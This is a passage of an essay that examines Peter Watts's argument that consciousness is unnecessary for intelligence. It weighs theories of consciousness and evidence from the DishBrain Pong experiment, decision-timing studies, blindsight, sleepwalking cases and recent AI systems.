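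The link runs in only one direction, however, because a system that acts to preserve itself need not have feelings. Several readers of the 2022 post pointed out that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot finish the job if someone turns it off. By 2024 Watts was making the same argument to McLaughlin about machines he did not assume were conscious. Another reader made a similar point about bacteria, which find food and avoid toxins with simple receptors.

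In his main objection, Watts accepts that the brain must compare needs and that much of this work is unconscious. The brain can estimate how many tigers are about and how far away the burrow is without any awareness of the sums. He asks why the last step should be different, when it only establishes which need is greatest. Solms's answer, as Watts reports it, is that needs differ in kind as well as amount, so the brain cannot reduce them to numbers on one scale. Watts calls this handwaving, since even categories have to be ranked if one is to win. He is right that Solms's answer does not explain the feeling. It explains why hunger and fear need different signals, but a car has different warning lights for oil and fuel without feeling anything. Watts repeated the objection to McLaughlin in 2024, adding that the answer might lie in mathematics he had not followed.

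Watts also calls the step from feeling to consciousness tautological. Solms disagrees. The programme for his January 2022 talk, the Active Inference Institute's *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms*, lists the claim that emotional feeling is intrinsically conscious, and then the claim that this rests on evidence and "not on semantic argument". Both may be partly right. It is true by definition that nobody has an unfelt feeling, but the question that matters is whether the brain's ranking of needs *is* a feeling, and that is a question of fact. Watts thought Solms had neglected two facts. Interfering with the claustrum, a structure in the cerebrum, can apparently leave people awake but blank. And people whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically separated sometimes seem to have two minds, although they have one brainstem. Neither fact refutes Solms, because the brainstem could be necessary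 for consciousness even if other parts of the brain are too.

The two theories also disagree. The mismatch between lips and voice in Morsella's example is a failure of prediction, and the brain corrects it without the person noticing a problem. Surprise alone therefore cannot be enough for consciousness. Solms can reply that people feel only the surprises that bear on a need, but that reply explains consciousness by the need rather than by the surprise.

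### DishBrain

Watts thought that the free-energy account had gained experimental support when researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs taught neurons in a dish to play the video game Pong. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cells from mouse embryos, or neurons derived from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes, a system they called DishBrain. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. The chip recorded activity in other areas, and the balance of activity between these areas moved the paddle up or down.

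The researchers could not reward the cells with food or points, so they sent the culture a brief, regular pulse across all the electrodes when the paddle hit the ball. When the paddle missed, they sent four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. If neurons act to reduce surprise, they should learn to hit the ball.

The main experiment covered 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a computer simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. They averaged more hits before a miss, and the increase was about six times its standard error for mouse cells and ten times for human cells, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In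 the last fifteen minutes, both the mouse and human cultures did better than every control group.

These figures show that the effect was reliable, but not that it was large. The human cultures began worse than the empty chips, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Even at the end, they did not have significantly more long rallies than the empty chips. The 239 sessions in which cultures played the game came from only twenty cultures. The cultures did not clearly retain anything from one day to the next, and seemed to relearn the game in each session. Watts himself noticed the modest scores and guessed that the researchers had picked their most impressive videos.

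A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation, some received silence after a hit or a miss, and for some the ball bounced and carried on after a miss. Only the first group improved. This shows that feedback matters, but not that the neurons were avoiding surprise. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder in the cells' activity as an indirect measure of surprise. Silence raised that disorder at least as much as random stimulation did, but the cells learned less from it. They also mention a more ordinary explanation, in which regular pulses strengthen the connections that were active during a hit and irregular pulses disrupt those that were active during a miss. They say their results support the free-energy theory but are not conclusive.

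The word "sentience" in the title caused more trouble than the experiment. The paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which involves no experience. Thirty neuroscientists objected. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the term to be deflationary, as in its technical use in work on free energy, and proposed that papers include glossaries. A glossary would help, but most readers take "sentience" to mean feeling, and a title has no room for a definition. The most sensible summary came from Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh, in Science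 Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She called the work robust and interesting, and described the behaviour as simple circuit responses.

Watts thought the researchers were being too cautious. In *The Pong Imperative* he reported that Kagan saw no signs of consciousness in the dish, and asked how anyone could be sure. He cited an argument that insects are conscious because they take in information about the world, monitor their own internal states and combine the two in a single model. He suggested that DishBrain does all three in a rudimentary way. It is doubtful that DishBrain monitors its own internal states, because Kagan and colleagues write that they could not give the cultures anything like proprioception, the sense of one's body and its movements, and a dish has no hunger or temperature to regulate.

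Watts's argument for consciousness here is odd, because a dish of neurons that learns without experience would have supported his position in 2006. If DishBrain feels nothing, it is a small living example of learning without consciousness. If it feels something, even simple learning in neurons may involve experience, which makes scramblers less plausible. The experiment cannot show which is true, because the paddle would move the same way in both cases.

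Watts drew a different lesson about motives from the Pong experiment. He wrote that a self-organising system wants predictability, and that survival is a separate matter. He imagined a culture that would learn to kill itself because it received soothing, regular signals whenever it cut off its own nutrients. This revives part of the view that Solms had called into question. If consciousness comes from reducing surprise, and reducing surprise can be fatal, then a conscious being might not care about survival. Solms could answer that his theory does not cover the dish because it has no needs of its own, but then its success at Pong does little to support him.

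### Veit and Bennett

The philosopher Walter Veit also connects consciousness with choosing between needs, but he starts from how animals live. An animal has to divide its time and energy between feeding, growing, mating and staying safe, and the best division changes with its age, condition and surroundings. Veit calls the difficulty of this problem pathological complexity. It is low for an animal that sits still and filters water, and much higher for one that moves about, hunts and can use its body in many ways. He proposes that consciousness evolved to deal with this complexity by making an animal's options feel good or bad, so that the animal can compare things as different as a meal and a mate.

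Veit's theory improves on PRISM by predicting which animals should be conscious and roughly when consciousness should have appeared. It also directly challenges Watts's second claim. Suzuki has doubted that consciousness is an adaptation, and a 2025 reply defended the idea that it is. Veit's main difficulty is connecting the evaluation with the feeling. Few biologists would deny that natural selection favours animals that weigh their options well, but if an animal could assign the same values without feeling them, the feeling might still be a spandrel, a by-product of selection for the weighing.

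The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett tries to close this gap. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, he argues that an organism sorts the world from the beginning by what is good or bad for it, rather than first receiving neutral information and then deciding how to feel about it. More abstract representations, including the organism's model of itself, build on this sorting. On this view, experience comes before the kind of intelligence humans have, and a human-level zombie is impossible. If Bennett is right, Watts's first claim fails, at least for intelligence like ours. Watts was reading the thesis in 2025 and had so far found it unconvincing. Bennett's argument probably has the same weak point as Solms's. A thermostat also sorts temperatures by whether they suit its setting, so Bennett has to show why more elaborate sorting amounts to experience.

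### Whether any theory could pass Watts's test

Theories that give consciousness a function describe what a process does, such as settling a conflict, ranking needs or correcting a prediction. If Chalmers is right, no such theory can answer Watts's test question, however detailed it is.

A theory could rule out the process occurring without experience only by showing that the two are the same thing. Naming a function is not enough. Chemists have established that water is H₂O, so nobody asks whether H₂O could fill a lake without there being any water in it. Solms and Bennett are attempting something similar. But chemists supported this identity by using it to explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Solms would have to use his to explain why fear feels different from hunger, and why the brain corrects so many of its errors without any feeling.

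A theory that fails the test may still be right about human evolution. That depends on whether ancestors with less of this capacity would have left fewer descendants than those with more. Morsella concedes that PRISM fails the test, but if the theory is true, consciousness is still an adaptation.

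## Evidence from experiments, case reports and machines

Watts relies on cases in which people or machines do something difficult, apparently without being aware of it, because nobody can compare ancestors who had more consciousness with ancestors who had less. Several of the cases from psychology look weaker now than when he first cited them, while the machines have become far more capable.

### Complex choices

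While the novel was being copy-edited, researchers reported that people make better complex choices without deliberating, and Watts added the finding to his Notes. He quotes one of the researchers, who thought that humans had evolved to decide things consciously but were "not very good at it." If they were right, the finding would be rare experimental support for his third claim, that consciousness lowers fitness.

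He is referring to *On Making the Right Choice* by Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2006. In the first of its four studies, volunteers read about four imaginary cars, each with either four or twelve features. The best car had 75% good features and the worst had 25%. Some volunteers then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams, and everyone chose a car. Those who had thought about the cars usually chose well when there were four features but badly when there were twelve. According to The Dish's news report *Thinking Unconsciously* (2007), only about 25% of them found the best of the complex cars, no better than guessing, compared with more than half of the distracted volunteers. But each group had only 18 to 22 people, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably.

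In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger test under the conditions that the theory's supporters had said would produce the strongest effect. Each of 399 psychology students made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In six earlier experiments by supporters, the figures had been 31% and 62%. The new data were almost eight times as likely if there was no effect as under a model based on those experiments.

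Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 comparisons, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, twelve favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The results that favoured distraction came from small studies. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.018, effectively zero, when they corrected for unfavourable results that had probably gone unpublished.

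Later evidence is mixed and does not re-establish the original finding. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) found no significant benefit in medical decisions. *Not Merely Experiential* (Garrison and Handley, 2017) found that distracted people judged potential roommates better but did not choose better ones. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) tested 822 people in three experiments and found the effect in only the first two. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) analysed 44 articles and found that 64% of the statistical tests were significant, although studies with such low statistical power should have produced about 30%. The count includes tests of other hypotheses, but a gap this large suggests that researchers reported their successes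 selectively.

Even the weaker slogan that Watts adopted in 2015, "Nonconscious Isn't Any Worse", goes beyond the evidence. The students in the large study consciously read 48 statements about the options before deliberation or distraction began. Those who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer did no better. Perhaps most of the students had already decided while reading, in which case the experiment compares only what they did after deciding. Distracted people are also conscious, and their thoughts can wander back to the problem. Steindorf and colleagues say this could explain the effect when it does appear.

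The 2006 paper also contradicts Watts's second claim, that consciousness has no function in humans. Watts used only the part of Dijksterhuis and colleagues' theory that supported his view, which is that unconscious thought can handle more information. They also argued that people need conscious attention to follow strict rules and cannot do arithmetic without it.

### The timing of decisions

Watts told Knych in 2025 that the brain makes decisions 7 to 10 seconds before the self is aware of making them. He took the figure from Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, which he had discussed in a blog post, *Living in the Past* (2008). His Notes had relied on older experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, in which the gap was at most half a second. Watts tends to exaggerate Libet's result. He told milk that the signal to move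 a finger is halfway down the arm before the conscious self decides to move it. In Libet's experiments, brain activity came before awareness, but volunteers still reported the urge to move about a fifth of a second before their muscles became active.

Soon and colleagues had people lie in a brain scanner and watch a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt like it, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program searched the scans for patterns that predicted which hand they would use. It found such patterns in two regions. The earliest appeared at the very front of the brain, seven seconds before the decision. Because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated that the predictive activity began up to ten seconds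 before the decision.

In the regions that gave the early predictions, the program was right between 50% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013) reports an accuracy of about 60% for a follow-up, with a lead of four seconds. The predictions were better than chance, but they do not show that the brain had already decided. A waiter who knows that a customer slightly prefers coffee to tea can also beat chance before the customer has thought about it. The accuracy could be low because the scanner measures neurons only indirectly, but then the experiment does not show how much the brain had settled. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, was more cautious than Watts. In a press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2008), he said that they did not yet know where the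 brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse it.

In 2008, Watts himself called the result more a proof of principle than a picture of daily life, pointing out that nobody would feel in control if their body leapt out of the way of a bus ten seconds before they thought of moving. He left this reservation out when he spoke to Knych. Choosing between two buttons for no reason is also an odd test of what consciousness is for, because there is nothing to think about. One reader asked whether the finding applied to activities such as writing a novel. Watts replied that it might, since William Burroughs swore he did not remember writing *Naked Lunch*, but Burroughs could have been conscious while writing it and forgotten the experience later.

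The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger has challenged the usual interpretation of Libet's experiments. Libet had recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that starts up to two seconds before people move of their own accord, and many researchers took its onset to be an unconscious decision. Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that it is largely random fluctuation. In a simple version of their model, the activity *x* changes over each short interval Δ*t* by

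(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

Here *I* is a steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push is usually too weak to trigger a movement by itself, so the person moves when a random fluctuation carries *x* over a threshold. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, made the noise more realistic by making each value resemble the ones before it, so that the activity drifts.

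Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. Since every recording ends at the threshold, the average slopes up towards it, even if nothing happened when the slope began. An average of share prices over the weeks before each record high would also slope upwards, even if prices moved at random. On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the time people report.

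Schurger's model has not settled what the readiness potential means. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity became less variable before actions people chose to take than before ones they took on instruction, which suggests some consistent preparation as well as noise. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested. The model also does not explain the results of Soon and colleagues, who found no overall rise in activity in the regions that predicted choices early, only patterns that differed between left and right choices.

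In *Debunking the Debunkers*, Watts replied to a 2019 article about Schurger's work. He accepted the research, but argued that a decision based on a dice roll is no freer than one based on a flowchart, and that both happen before awareness. He is right about the dice, but that point concerns free will rather than whether consciousness is adaptive. And if the early build-up is only noise, it is not a decision made before awareness.

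He also argued that everything we are conscious of must have earlier, unconscious causes, because neurons have to fire before we can be aware of anything. In 2008 he had used the same argument against the idea that consciousness can veto an unconscious decision, since the veto would need unconscious causes too. But a domino in the middle of a row has earlier causes and still knocks over the next one. To support his second claim, Watts needs evidence that awareness has no useful effects, which experiments on what comes before it cannot provide.

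### People with blindsight

People with blindsight are blind in part or all of their visual field, but they can point to a light they say they cannot see, or tell which way it is moving, far more accurately than by guessing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as TN, who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything despite having lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain.

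These abilities are more limited than the novel's title may suggest. Patients generally need an experimenter to tell them that something is there and ask them to guess, often from a short list of answers. They do not spontaneously use the blind part of their visual field to plan, and they can detect only crude information there. Ned Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who had learned to prompt himself and simply knew what was in front of him without seeing it. Such a person would make Watts's case much stronger, but nobody has found one.

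The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that blindsight is unconscious. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he argued that patients have faint, abnormal experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. He uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a signal from how much evidence they require before saying yes. A cautious person with a weak signal will often say no when asked whether anything was there, but if asked whether it was on the left or the right, they have to choose, and the weak signal is enough to make the choice accurate. Some patients also describe experiences in the blind area. GY, one of the most studied patients, compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow moving on a black background.

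Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied the same year that caution might explain some of the findings but not all of them together. They also argued that a strict threshold might belong to perception itself rather than to a choice about what to say. In that case, a signal below the threshold is not experienced, though it can still guide a guess. Navindra Persaud and colleagues had reported in 2011 that when they made GY's performance equal on his good and blind sides, he was still aware of more on the good side. That is hard to explain if awareness depends only on how well he can detect things, but it does not show that he experienced nothing on the blind side.

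If Phillips is right, Watts cannot use blindsight as an example of seeing without experience. If Michel and Lau are right, blindsight supports his first claim, that intelligence does not require consciousness, but only for simple visual tasks. It gives little support to his second claim, because these patients are worse off than people with normal sight, and the brain damage that may have removed their experience also removed much else.

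### Sleepwalking

Watts told Knych about a man in Toronto who drove across town, stabbed his mother-in-law to death, cleaned up, went back and got caught, all while asleep. This appears to be the case of Kenneth Parks, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in *R v Parks* (1992). Early one morning in May 1987, Parks drove about 23 kilometres from Pickering to his parents-in-law's home in Scarborough, where he killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station with severe cuts to his hands and told officers that he thought he had killed people, rather than cleaning up and going home as in Watts's account.

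Medical experts testified that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. But the acquittal meant only that the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily. No court had to decide whether he had experienced anything during the attack, and people can be aware of involuntary actions, such as hiccups.

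Case reports are weak evidence that experience was absent, because they rely mainly on what the person remembers afterwards. Parks later recalled a glimpse of his mother-in-law's face, though that memory may date from the moment he woke. Other sleepwalkers remember more. Delphine Oudiette and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 70% of the adult patients they studied could recall at least one dreamlike experience from an episode. A sleepwalker who is acting out a dream has experiences, even if they misrepresent the world, and so is not a zombie. Even complete amnesia would not show that experience was absent, since people who drink too much can hold a conversation and remember none of it the next day.

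Watts gives other examples with the same weakness, including a man who can draw detailed cityscapes only in his sleep. These cases show that complicated behaviour can continue without normal wakefulness, self-control or memory, which is good evidence against the idea that people consciously supervise everything they do. But even if Parks felt nothing, his case gives little reason to think that people would do as well without consciousness. He was on good terms with his wife's parents and had no motive for hurting them, and whatever guided his behaviour took no account of that.

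### Machines

Watts is right that machines can converse and prove theorems. As of late 2026, AI systems converse fluently, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve.

In early November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts had worked through the proof and understood it. The proof checker Lean has also certified the proof, and that certification is valid whether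 or not the system felt anything.

This is the best evidence for Watts's first claim if the system was not conscious, but he can't assume that it wasn't. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that current language models may be conscious to some extent. Watts does not dismiss the idea, although he told Knych that many of Hinton's colleagues think it goes too far. Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, and if he is right, the system was not conscious and supports Watts's claim. Asking language models whether they are conscious doesn't help, because they are trained on text by people who constantly describe their experiences, and they could produce the same descriptions whether or not they had experiences themselves.

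Watts has also become less sure that comprehension differs from pattern matching. He wrote in the novel that it does, but when his interviewer reminded him of the line in 2025, he answered that perhaps the two are the same, since nobody knows what comprehension consists of.

One of Watts's own earlier stories, *Starfish* (1999), suggests why it is hard to judge whether a machine does the same work as a person. In it, a network of cultured neurons runs the ventilation in the London Underground. The network has learned to turn on the fans in response to a clock on the wall, though it seems to be responding to the arrival of passengers. When vandals smash the clock, the fans stay off and people suffocate. Two systems can behave identically in every test and still differ when circumstances change, so a machine's success at a task is not enough to show that it could replace a person in general.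 The story doesn't show that consciousness would have prevented the mistake, since conscious people also learn the wrong lessons.

Conscious people also designed these systems, chose what to train them on and wrote most of the text. This weakens them as models for scramblers, which had no conscious ancestors or teachers that we know of. It does not refute the first claim, because not every capable machine has learned from human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. But people still supplied those rules and the goal of winning, and a board game is much simpler than the world an animal has to survive in.

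We can learn much less about evolution from the machines. Engineers can add processors and electricity, whereas evolving brains were limited to neurons and the energy animals could get from food. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the computers that run a large language model. If these machines are not conscious, their higher power use fits poorly with Watts's complaint that consciousness is what makes thinking use so much energy. It doesn't prove that consciousness saves energy, because brains and chips differ in many other ways.
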